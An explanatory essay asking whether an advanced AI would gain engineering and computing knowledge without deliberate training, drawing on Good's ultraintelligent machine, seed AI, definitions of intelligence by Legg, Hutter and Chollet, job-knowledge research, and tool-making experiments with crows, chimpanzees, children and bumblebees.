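# Whether advanced AI would acquire engineering and computing knowledge without special training

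## The question and the terms it needs

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good made an argument that still underlies much of the discussion of self-improving machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

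Intelligence may not bring the ability to design machines. For almost all of history, humans were more intelligent than every other species but knew nothing of circuits or code. If intelligence alone did not give them engineering knowledge, an intelligent machine might also lack it until someone supplied it. Whether Good's definition already excludes such a machine is a separate question.

Good expected people to do some teaching. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a "baby Newton" for a little more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In the 1965 paper, the machine would still have an instructor. It would learn through positive and negative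 reinforcement, much as a child does, and would need a good command of ordinary language to be taught rapidly.

Alan Turing had made a similar proposal in 1950. Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI* that Turing wanted to program an imitation of a child's mind and educate it into adulthood, because writing an adult mind directly would take far more work. Both men proposed to school the machine before expecting achievements from it. Neither proposal settles how far a machine would get in engineering without lessons in the subject.

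### Self-improvement, seed AI and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, like many of its competitors, was pursuing it. Sources differ on how much of the work the AI has to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, a point the company said AI had not yet reached. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "recursive improvement" more broadly, for any mechanism by which AI systems help to improve the next generation, including by producing better training data.

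The phrase "self-improvement" is broader still. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), researchers apply it to a model that revises its own draft answer, to agents that rewrite their own code and to systems that carry out AI research autonomously. These activities require very different amounts of engineering knowledge, since a model can revise a paragraph without knowing anything about how people build models.

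A seed AI is an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term, gave this definition in *Re: AI*, a 1999 mailing-list message. He expected a seed AI to redesign itself, then use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI* page, such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence. It would still need some knowledge of software, because a machine that learned quickly but could not understand its own code would not meet the definition. In a 1951 book review, reproduced on the quotation page *recursive self-improvement*, Good had similarly written that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming.

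An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by recursive self-improvement. Good's 1962 essay also predicts an "explosive" development in science, defined in a note as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science.

### Four meanings of "capable"

People who ask whether an AI would be capable of engineering may be asking about its ability to learn, the knowledge it already has, its practised skill, or its access to tools and materials. Good's example of Isaac Newton helps distinguish these meanings. Newton was undoubtedly gifted, but he died in 1727, more than a century before anyone designed a general-purpose computer.

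*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as, roughly, the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition allows for the system's priors (what it starts out with), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Of two systems with similar priors and experience, the more intelligent is the one that turns them into skill more efficiently. On this account, skill is the output of intelligence and is separate from it. General intelligence, likewise, is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, which Newton had in abundance, and is distinct from whatever the learner has learned so far.

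Engineering knowledge consists of the facts, methods and skills that people need to design and build working software, electronics or machines. Newton knew mechanics, optics and calculus, and he had some engineering knowledge, since he built his own telescope. He knew nothing about electronics or software.

If someone gave Newton the textbooks, after a year of reading he could probably explain how an amplifier works, but the first one he built would probably still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports that many philosophers distinguish skills from other abilities because skills take practice to develop and maintain. Others treat a skill as simply a kind of knowledge of facts. The entry also discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but can apparently still pass on the know-how. If that description is right, a person can have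 the knowledge without being able to perform the skill, as Newton would after reading the textbooks.

Whether someone can do something also depends on tools and materials. The same entry describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet or ball. She keeps the general ability to serve, which she has from training and practice, but she lacks the specific ability because she doesn't have what she needs. Newton would be in her position if he went home to the seventeenth century with a complete education in electronics, because he would have no purified silicon or electricity supply. An AI system is in much the same position if it can write a program but has no computer to run it on, or can design a chip but has no way to get a factory to make it.

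On his first day at a modern university, Newton would have the ability to learn engineering but very little else that the work requires. Ten years later he might have all of it. People who agreed about everything he could and could not do on that first day could still disagree about whether he was "capable of building a computer."

### How developers build a language model

The same distinctions apply to language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run an enormous body of text through the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Nobody has to plan lessons, because a model that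 gets better at predicting the next line of a cookery book also learns something about cooking, and if the text includes computer programs, it learns something about programming.

The steps are easy to follow in talkie, a small language model from April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) pretrained the model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They call it a vintage language model, meaning one whose training text all dates from before a chosen point in history.

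Pretraining yields a base model, which continues a piece of text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers make it more reliable at both by giving it examples of good responses, collecting ratings of its answers, or setting it tasks that a computer can score, and adjusting the weights to make good responses more likely. Levine and colleagues could not use ordinary chat examples, which would have brought in modern knowledge and manners, so they drew instructions and responses from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had talkie respond to newly written prompts and trained it towards the responses that a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged better. On a set of test prompts, Claude's average rating of talkie for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training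 on conversations between talkie and another Claude model corrected smaller remaining flaws.

Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining plus post-training as the core of today's paradigm. They add test-time scaling, which spends extra computation while the model works on an answer, and scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

Ordinary use of a model does not change its weights, but the model can still learn a task from examples or documents in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Levine and colleagues tested this on talkie with Python, a programming language created decades after talkie's training text ends. They put several short Python functions in the prompt and asked for a new one. In one case the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie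 produced the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A model loses what it learns this way once the text is no longer in the prompt.

### What "without special training" can mean

Special training is training that developers choose or reward in order to teach a particular subject. It does not have to involve human teachers or examples. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. The system used no data from human games and improved by playing against itself millions of times. This was still special training, because DeepMind designed the process to produce a Go player.

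For any given subject, a model's training falls into one of four cases. The table takes computer programming as the subject.

| Case | What the training contains | Newton's equivalent | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on the subject | The life he actually led | talkie, whose text stops before digital computers |
| Incidental | The subject, though nobody aimed at it | The run of a modern library that happens to stock programming books | A model that learns from general web pages, some of which contain code |
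| Adjacent | Related skills that developers teach on purpose, without the subject itself | A modern degree in logic and mathematics with no computing | A model that developers reward for mathematical proofs and never for programs |
| Deliberate | The subject, which developers teach on purpose | A degree in computer science | AlphaDev, DeepMind's system for finding faster sorting algorithms |

Levine and colleagues built the web-trained model in the table as a "modern twin" of talkie. They used the same architecture and amount of training computation, but pretrained it on web text instead of old books. Comparing the two models makes it possible to compare absent and incidental training while keeping the model's design the same.

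Which case applies depends on the subject as well as the model. Talkie's text contains no computer programs, but it does contain patents and scientific journals up to 1930, so talkie was incidentally trained on much of the mechanical and electrical engineering of that period. It is also hard to keep a subject out of the training text. Levine and colleagues filtered theirs for anachronisms, but talkie still learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Post-training also introduced modern influence, and an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles after it.

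Different cases can also apply to the same model at different stages. If developers pretrain a model on web text that includes code and then reward it only for proofs, its training in programming is incidental at the first stage and adjacent at the second. If they keep programming out of both stages and a user later pastes a programming manual into the prompt, the training still counts as absent, but the model could learn from the manual.

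The phrase "without special training" rules out only deliberate training in engineering, which leaves at least three cases. A model's training may have contained no engineering at all, so that it would have to work the subject out from whatever else it knew. The model may have met engineering incidentally in a vast body of text, so that it had only to absorb what other people had written. Or it may have been trained thoroughly in mathematics or physics and have to apply those skills to engineering. The answer may differ between these cases, so two people can give opposite answers and both be right if one is thinking of a model trained on the web and the other of Newton in 1690, who had no modern engineering texts to learn from.

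## Whether general intelligence includes engineering ability by definition

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes engineering ability, because Good counted the design of machines among the activities in which such a machine surpasses people. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) similarly describes a superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain", and adds that it would by definition be much better at inventing than people are.

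Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* uses slightly looser wording, requiring superiority only in "practically every field, including scientific creativity". Read literally, this would allow a superintelligence to be hopeless at circuit design, but hardly at engineering as a whole.

These results come from the choice of words. If a "super-linguist" is a person who speaks every living language, then a super-linguist speaks Basque by definition, but we can't learn from this whether such a person exists or how she learned Basque. Similarly, Good's definition leaves open whether anyone will ever build an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that reasoned better than any person but knew no electronics would not yet qualify, though it might later.

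Bostrom points out that new copies of an artificial intellect could have knowledge without being taught, because each can start with everything its predecessors knew. Only the first machine would have to learn engineering, but it would still need a source for that knowledge.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually set a lower bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on abilities that psychologists measure in people. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), the general-knowledge part of the score covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Engineering is not on the list, so a machine could earn full marks for general knowledge without being able to design a radio, which most well-educated adults can't do either. GPT-5, an OpenAI model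 from 2025, scored 90 out of 100 on this part.

In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. People can learn engineering, so an agent that is general in this sense can learn it too, but the definition doesn't require it to know any engineering already.

### Intelligence as achieving goals

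The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to human beings. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and picks its next action.
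- μ is an environment, which sends the agent an observation and a reward at each step. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
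- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose a simple guessing game takes 10 bits to describe and a game about designing circuits takes 40. Both figures are invented, and a realistic circuit game would need far more. The guessing game has a weight of 1 in 1,024 and the circuit game about 1 in a trillion, so a perfect result in the circuit game adds about a billionth as much to the score as one in the guessing game.

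For this reason specialists do badly. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, would collect a high reward in the chess environment and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That learner would lose every game of chess against Deep Blue, but it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

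The formula does not require the agent to know anything in advance. In each environment, the agent starts with an empty history and must learn what works from its observations and rewards. The formula places no limits on what is inside the agent, so stored knowledge can raise the score, but only in environments where that knowledge is useful. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with no facts about its environment, only a preference for simple explanations, yet it approaches the best possible performance wherever a general agent could do so. On this measure, the most intelligent agent possible would start out knowing no engineering, but would learn some if its rewards depended on it and its environment made that possible.

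A high score does not quite guarantee even that, because any one complicated environment has so little weight that an agent could fail in it completely and still lose almost none of its score.

Legg and Hutter also discuss a 1921 definition of intelligence by V. A. C. Henmon that includes knowledge: "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." Under that definition, reading an electronics textbook would make a person more intelligent. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, since it contains a great deal of knowledge, and conclude that knowledge counts only if the agent can use it. They also compare an adult with a child, who adapts quickly but makes mistakes that experience would prevent. In their view, solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence is closer to the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

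### Intelligence as acquiring skill

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into skill, which separates intelligence from knowledge more sharply. *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a formula for how much of a skill a system has before training. The system's priors for a task are (H − H′) / H, where H is the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and H′ is the length of the shortest program that could produce that solution with the untrained system as its input. If a circuit-design program takes 1,000 bits and the untrained system already contains all but the last 100, its priors are 0.9. If it contains nothing useful, they are 0.

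A system with priors of 0.9 will soon design good circuits, but this counts little toward its intelligence because its developers supplied most of the skill. Chollet says that unlimited priors let developers "buy" performance, and that unlimited experience can have a similar effect. A system with priors close to 0 could be far more intelligent and still know nothing about circuits.

Chollet also defines a system's scope, which is the set of tasks it could learn to do well enough with suitable training. A system with no knowledge of transistors can therefore have electronics within its scope. On this account, an intelligence is "general" if its scope is about as wide as the range of human activities. Since people learn engineering, a system with the full human scope could learn it too, given the right training. Chollet's proposed intelligence test, however, would not test engineering. It would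 rely only on what he thinks people are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and would exclude anything they have to learn, including language.

People reasonably conclude that someone who designs a good circuit is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing how. Chollet makes this point about chess, and argues that the inference fails for machines because their developers may have built the skill in. It is just as risky to conclude that a machine is unintelligent because it knows nothing about circuits, since it may never have had the chance to learn about them.

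One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be valid in other contexts.

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction in people. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason flexibly and solve problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Later researchers subdivided both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a widely used scheme with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, general verbal and cultural knowledge, and knowledge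 of a specific field, such as electronics. Someone can therefore be strong in the first two and have none of the third.

### How ability predicts learning in people

In people, the two kinds of intelligence usually go together. *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (Hunter, 1986) reviewed hundreds of studies of how well general cognitive ability, which intelligence tests estimate, predicts workers' job knowledge and performance. In civilian jobs, ability correlated with job knowledge at .80, and job knowledge correlated with performance at .80, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At .80, differences in ability would account for 64% of the variation in job knowledge.

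Ree, Carretta and Teachout (1995), in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, followed the process over time in 3,428 officers who had completed a 53-week flying course. They estimated ability from verbal and mathematical tests taken before the course, and prior job knowledge from tests on aviation and flight instruments. They measured learning during the course by grades on 11 written exams, and flying skill by grades on six test flights with examiners who had not taught the students. More able students learned more from the classes, and this knowledge made them better pilots, but ability had no separate effect on their flying. Prior knowledge of aviation helped in the early flights but made almost no difference to how much students learned later.

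An experiment with 200 undergraduates had a similar result. The students took tests of ability and job knowledge, then ran a computer simulation of dispatching trucks. *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* (2005) reports that job knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and that ability affected performance through knowledge.

More recent work suggests that the older estimates of the correlation between ability and job performance were too high. Employers tend to hire people with good test scores, so the workers in a study may differ less in ability than the applicants did. This makes the correlation look weaker than it is, and researchers adjust it upwards to compensate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, found that these adjustments were often too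 large. Many studies had tested existing employees chosen by another method, such as an interview. Such selection narrows the range of test scores only slightly, so the right adjustment is usually below 10%. If an employer had hired the top half of applicants on the test itself, the right adjustment would be 67%.

After the correction, the average estimates for many hiring methods fell by .10 to .20. In the new ranking, reported in HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, structured interviews came first with a correlation of .42, job-knowledge tests had a correlation of .40, and cognitive ability was fifth. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16 before any adjustment.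 *Response to Speculations about Concurrent Validities in Selection* defends the older adjustments and disputes that ability predicts performance much less well than earlier studies reported.

These revisions concern job performance, so they do not directly overturn Hunter's correlation of .80 between ability and job knowledge. But that correlation may also be lower, since Sackett and colleagues cite an earlier review that put the correlation between tests of the two at .48, which would account for only 23% of the variation in job knowledge.

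Even the higher figure would provide little evidence about a machine that nobody had taught. Hunter's evidence is about people in jobs, and every officer in the Air Force sample had taken a year of lessons. When people have similar opportunities to learn, the more able ones tend to learn more. The studies did not test what an able person would know about flying without any access to lessons, manuals or aircraft.

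### Whether intelligence has a single scale

In everyday terms, the question is whether a machine "smarter than animals" or "smarter than people" could do engineering. The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that such phrases have no clear meaning. Nobody has the evidence to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, as should be possible if intelligence were a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly concludes that minds differ in kind along many dimensions, that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that no mind can be the best at everything because design always involves trade-offs.

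If Kelly is right, there is no overall ranking that puts a machine above the animals, so nobody can infer engineering ability from a machine's rank. One can still ask whether a particular machine could learn to design a circuit, because answering that doesn't require an overall ranking.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept part of this criticism. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, they agree that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, since human intelligence, despite its limits, put people on the moon. They say a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

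This is a good answer to the claim that no mind can be far ahead of another, but it is less useful for deciding whether intelligence includes engineering ability. Yudkowsky and Soares use a feat of engineering to show how large the gap between minds is, so it would be circular to use that gap to show that any mind that far ahead could do engineering.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a position closer to Kelly's. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. A system has more of it if it can use information to reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But they deny that it can be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices about which goals and environments matter most. Legg and Hutter's formula is open to this objection because its weights depend on the computer used to measure program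 length. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that a different choice of computer can change which of two agents scores higher.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, in unfamiliar combinations. A person's talent for mathematics is a fair sign that they could manage an engineering degree, but a machine's excellent performance on one type of task does not justify concluding that it would do well on another. Likewise, a ridiculous mistake in a circuit diagram would not show that the machine lacked general intelligence.

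The trade-offs that Kelly describes could even favour specialists. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a blog post, imagines minds with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three to get a mind's power. If minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) were equally hard to build, their powers would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind would be the most powerful. The numbers are made up, and the post's author still thinks general intelligence is possible. A commenter replies that people learned to specialise in chemical engineering and programming, although evolution had never produced a mind specialised for either. At least one general learner has therefore been able to learn engineering.

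### Three imagined systems

The definitions disagree most clearly about systems that have some of these qualities but not others. One hypothetical system could master any human subject from a short course, but it has just been switched on and has no data. A second has read every engineering textbook but learns slowly. It can produce any standard amplifier, but given a new component and a ten-page manual, it needs thousands of worked examples before it can use the part. A third designs circuits better than any person but can do nothing else.

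| Test | Fast learner with no data | Well-read slow learner | Circuit specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surpasses people at every intellectual activity | No | No | No |
| Achieves goals in many environments (Υ) | Yes, as it gains experience | Only where its reading helps | No |
| Acquires new skills efficiently | Yes | No | No |
| Has high crystallised intelligence | No | Yes | Only in circuits |
| Can design a circuit today | No | Yes, of a familiar kind | Yes |
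| Could soon learn to design an engine | Yes, with a course | It already knows the standard designs | No |

The fast learner is the most intelligent of the three according to Chollet and to Legg and Hutter, but it is the only one that cannot design a circuit today. The specialist is the best circuit designer and the least general. None of the three is ultraintelligent, although the fast learner might become so with enough education.

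*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that, on tests adapted from human psychology, language models of 2024 and 2025 were highly proficient in areas that depend on knowledge but had serious weaknesses in more basic abilities, especially storing new long-term memories.

An employer who needed a circuit tomorrow would choose the specialist. An employer with a year and a good technical library would do better to choose the fast learner, which could learn to design the circuit and then the engine. Without the library, the fast learner would have to work out electronics for itself, and none of these definitions implies that it could.

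## The comparison with animals that cannot build advanced tools

Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees are real learners that have never had a library, unlike the fast learner, which is imaginary. They solve problems, remember the solutions and sometimes pass them on, but only humans have built a radio. This looks like direct evidence that a being can be intelligent without knowing any engineering.

### Hall's argument from animals

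Hall set out a version of this reasoning in 2007 and called it the argument from animals. He lists species that people have called intelligent, including crows, grey parrots, dolphins, whales and chimpanzees. All of them learn, and some teach. Most mammalian predators train their young to hunt, and cats house-train their kittens. But Hall writes that "chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI", even with unlimited time.

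His target is what he calls universality, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. This is a much higher bar than engineering ability. Even if people managed to build a machine as intelligent as themselves, Hall notes, neither they nor the machine would necessarily be able to go on improving forever. Step by step, his argument runs as follows:

1. Crows, parrots, dolphins, whales and chimpanzees are intelligent, and all of them learn.
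2. Each species has a ceiling on the concepts, and even the associations, that it can form.
3. A chimpanzee therefore cannot build a mind equal to its own.
4. People are animals too. They learn rapidly in childhood, in set phases such as language acquisition, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world.
5. No known intelligence, human or animal, has improved itself without limit.
6. Anyone who thinks that a machine could do so must explain how, and nobody has.

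Hall asserts the ceiling in step 2 without citing any experiments. The word "never" in step 3 is also a stronger claim than observation can support. Someone who studied humans 50,000 years ago would have found no metal, no writing and no sign that either was coming, and might have concluded that humans would never build a computer.

The argument ends by generalizing from animals to any mind. Hall concludes only that believers in universality have the burden of proof. The animals are weak evidence for the bolder claim that no possible mind can do what no animal has done, because their brains all evolved on one planet, under pressure to find food, avoid predators and raise young. Nobody designed those brains, and nobody can copy them or make them ten times larger.

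The bolder version of the comparison fails completely if the subject is engineering rather than unlimited self-improvement. The sample includes people, who design machines, so whatever stops a chimpanzee from building a radio does not stop every animal.

### The threshold in human evolution

Hall himself gives the counter-argument, which he calls the argument from human uniqueness. He says humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 5 million years ago and still have almost the same genes. Yet there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, and about that many human babies are born every eight hours. Hall attributes the difference to technology and concludes that our ancestors crossed "some mental watershed" that the ancestors of chimpanzees did not.

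Hall draws the same conclusion from the Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours. They had stone tools, clothing and fire, and survived an ice age in Europe, but according to Hall their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. They disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans arriving in Europe. Hall infers that Neanderthals had more specialised mental organs and that modern humans had a general-purpose one. Old tools are weak evidence for this, and Hall warns in a footnote that his main source on Neanderthals, from 1992, was already well out of date.

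If there was such a threshold, animals' failure to build advanced tools is evidence only about minds below it. Hall accepts this, and concludes that the case against self-improving machines mostly generalises from brains and programs that had not reached universality.

The forum post *AI self-improvement is possible* argues that the genetic and anatomical changes between early mammals and early apes were much greater than those between early apes and humans, but that the later, smaller changes brought the greater gain in intelligence. Dolphins and elephants are also fairly intelligent, but neither reached the human level at around the same time. The post concludes that evolution could not reach that level through small steps that each brought a net benefit. However, it gives no way to measure the two gains in intelligence, and one species crossing a threshold is not much evidence about where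 the threshold lies.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the great leap came much later, between early humans and modern ones, and that it took thousands of years and was as much cultural as biological. He accepts that individual people differ from individual chimpanzees, mainly because people can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate more. But he points out that early humans, who presumably had about the same potential as people today, had no science and very little technology. He adds that going from no symbolic language to some can happen only once, so the gap between a very advanced machine and people would not be like the gap between people and chimpanzees.

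Hall thinks the decisive change happened in the brain, while Vinding attributes most of it to culture. Vinding is right that a human brain achieves little alone, but the brain must matter too, because a chimpanzee that grew up in a university library would still not learn electronics. A machine might likewise have to pass Hall's threshold before it could benefit from the culture Vinding describes.

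### A ceiling on concepts

Researchers have tested animals on problems that require a new tool, which gives some idea of the limits of their abilities. New Caledonian crows do unusually well. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes two captive birds that had to choose between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and the female, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

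The researchers then ran trials with only a straight piece of garden wire, 9 centimetres long. Betty almost always tried the straight wire first. To bend it, she wedged one end in sticky tape or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. A bird got the food in ten trials, nine times with a hook Betty had made and once when the male used the unbent wire. In seven more trials, not counted here, a bird dropped the wire down the tube and could not get it back.

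Betty had used ready-made hooks before, but as far as the researchers knew she had never seen anyone make one. Her only experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) describes a follow-up with aluminium strips, which she quickly found new ways to bend. When the task required her to unbend a strip instead, she did so correctly on four of five trials.

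Betty the crow's invention now looks less original, because wild New Caledonian crows bend their tools naturally, according to the University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt ‘clever crow’ rethink*. *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick*, a Science News report on tests of 18 wild-caught crows, explains that Betty was caught in the wild as a juvenile, so she may have bent twigs before she ever saw a wire. But rooks, which are not known to use tools to find food in the wild, also bent wire into hooks when a different team gave them the same problem in 2009, so an inherited habit of bending twigs can't fully explain their behavior.

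Joining parts is closer to engineering. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018), eight crows used long sticks to push food along a track and out of a transparent box. The researchers then replaced the sticks with pieces that were all too short. Some were hollow, such as syringe barrels, and others were thin enough to fit inside them. Without being shown how, four crows joined two pieces and used them to get the food, after handling the parts for no more than about six minutes. The other four kept poking at the food with pieces that could not reach it.

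The successful birds generally built a tool when they needed one. They began with a joined tool in 79.2% of trials when the food was far away, and in 29.2% when it was close enough to reach with a single piece. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the four birds. When the researchers supplied even shorter pieces, one crow, Mango, made tools from three and four parts. Two others kept making two-part tools that were too short and never tried to add a third piece.

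Sultan, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied about a century ago, handled two bamboo rods for over an hour before he joined them. A person had first given him a hint by poking a finger into the hollow end of one rod. Weir and colleagues also mention chimpanzees that repeatedly failed to straighten a bent pipe to reach an apple unless someone coached them.

These results support Hall's idea of a ceiling, but not the idea that the ceiling is the same for a whole species or matches an animal's place in a general ranking. Mango saw that a tool could become part of a longer tool, but two other members of his species apparently did not.

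We should not read too much into such failures, because young children fail at similar tasks. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, gave children much the same problem as Betty's, with a pipe cleaner instead of wire. Children aged 3 to 5 consistently failed to make a hook. But four-year-olds chose a hook over a straight tool when offered both, and even the youngest could easily make one after watching an adult do it. According to the International Cognition and Culture Institute, just over half of 8-year-olds and 80% of 10-year-olds solved the problem unaided. Bushman children in Africa, who grow up with fewer ready-made tools and more need to make their own, did about as well as Western children.

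Betty had an advantage in this comparison because she had already used hooks. The University of Birmingham's *paper explores childrens tool innovation* reports that, when given the same advantage, children aged 4 to 7 did at least as well as the birds. The hardest part for children seems to be coming up with the idea of a hook.

A failure to invent something is weak evidence about what a mind could learn. A five-year-old who can't invent a hook may be designing bridges twenty years later, while Betty the crow, who could make a hook, would never have learned to design a bridge.

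Existing language models do not have the same ceiling as animals. Even talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, could adapt a short Python program, and no crow or chimpanzee has done anything comparable. A given model may have a higher ceiling of its own, but nobody can locate it by studying animals.

### No language or teaching

An animal that cannot invent a technique may still learn it from another animal. Researchers disagree about how far chimpanzees do this. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes two possibilities. A chimpanzee may copy another's actions, or it may see only the result and find its own way of getting there. Some researchers argue that apes do not copy know-how at all. They think that each ape works out such skills for itself, with others at most drawing its attention to the right place or object. They call the skills that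 members of a species can discover alone that species' "zone of latent solutions".

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia, with 66 chimpanzees in two groups. They gave each group a box of peanuts that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in a hole in the drawer and push the drawer back. The researchers left about 75 balls lying around. In three months not one chimpanzee worked the mechanism, though both groups once broke the lid off and helped themselves. The boxes stayed for eight more months, with less careful monitoring, and nobody ever found a ball inside.

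The researchers then trained one adult female from each group, in sessions of about 20 minutes on eight days, and put her back among the others. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to use the box, each after watching at least nine successful attempts. By the researchers' most cautious estimate, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would solve the box at least 5.6 times as fast as a similar one that had seen none. But a chimpanzee called Renate saw the trick 406 times and never learned it. The researchers say further studies are needed to determine whether the learners copied the know-how itself or picked up something simpler, such as which objects mattered.

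Even insects can learn in this way. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one, which turned the lid and uncovered sugar solution. Pushing the blue tab alone gave no reward. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days and a third for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee opened one.

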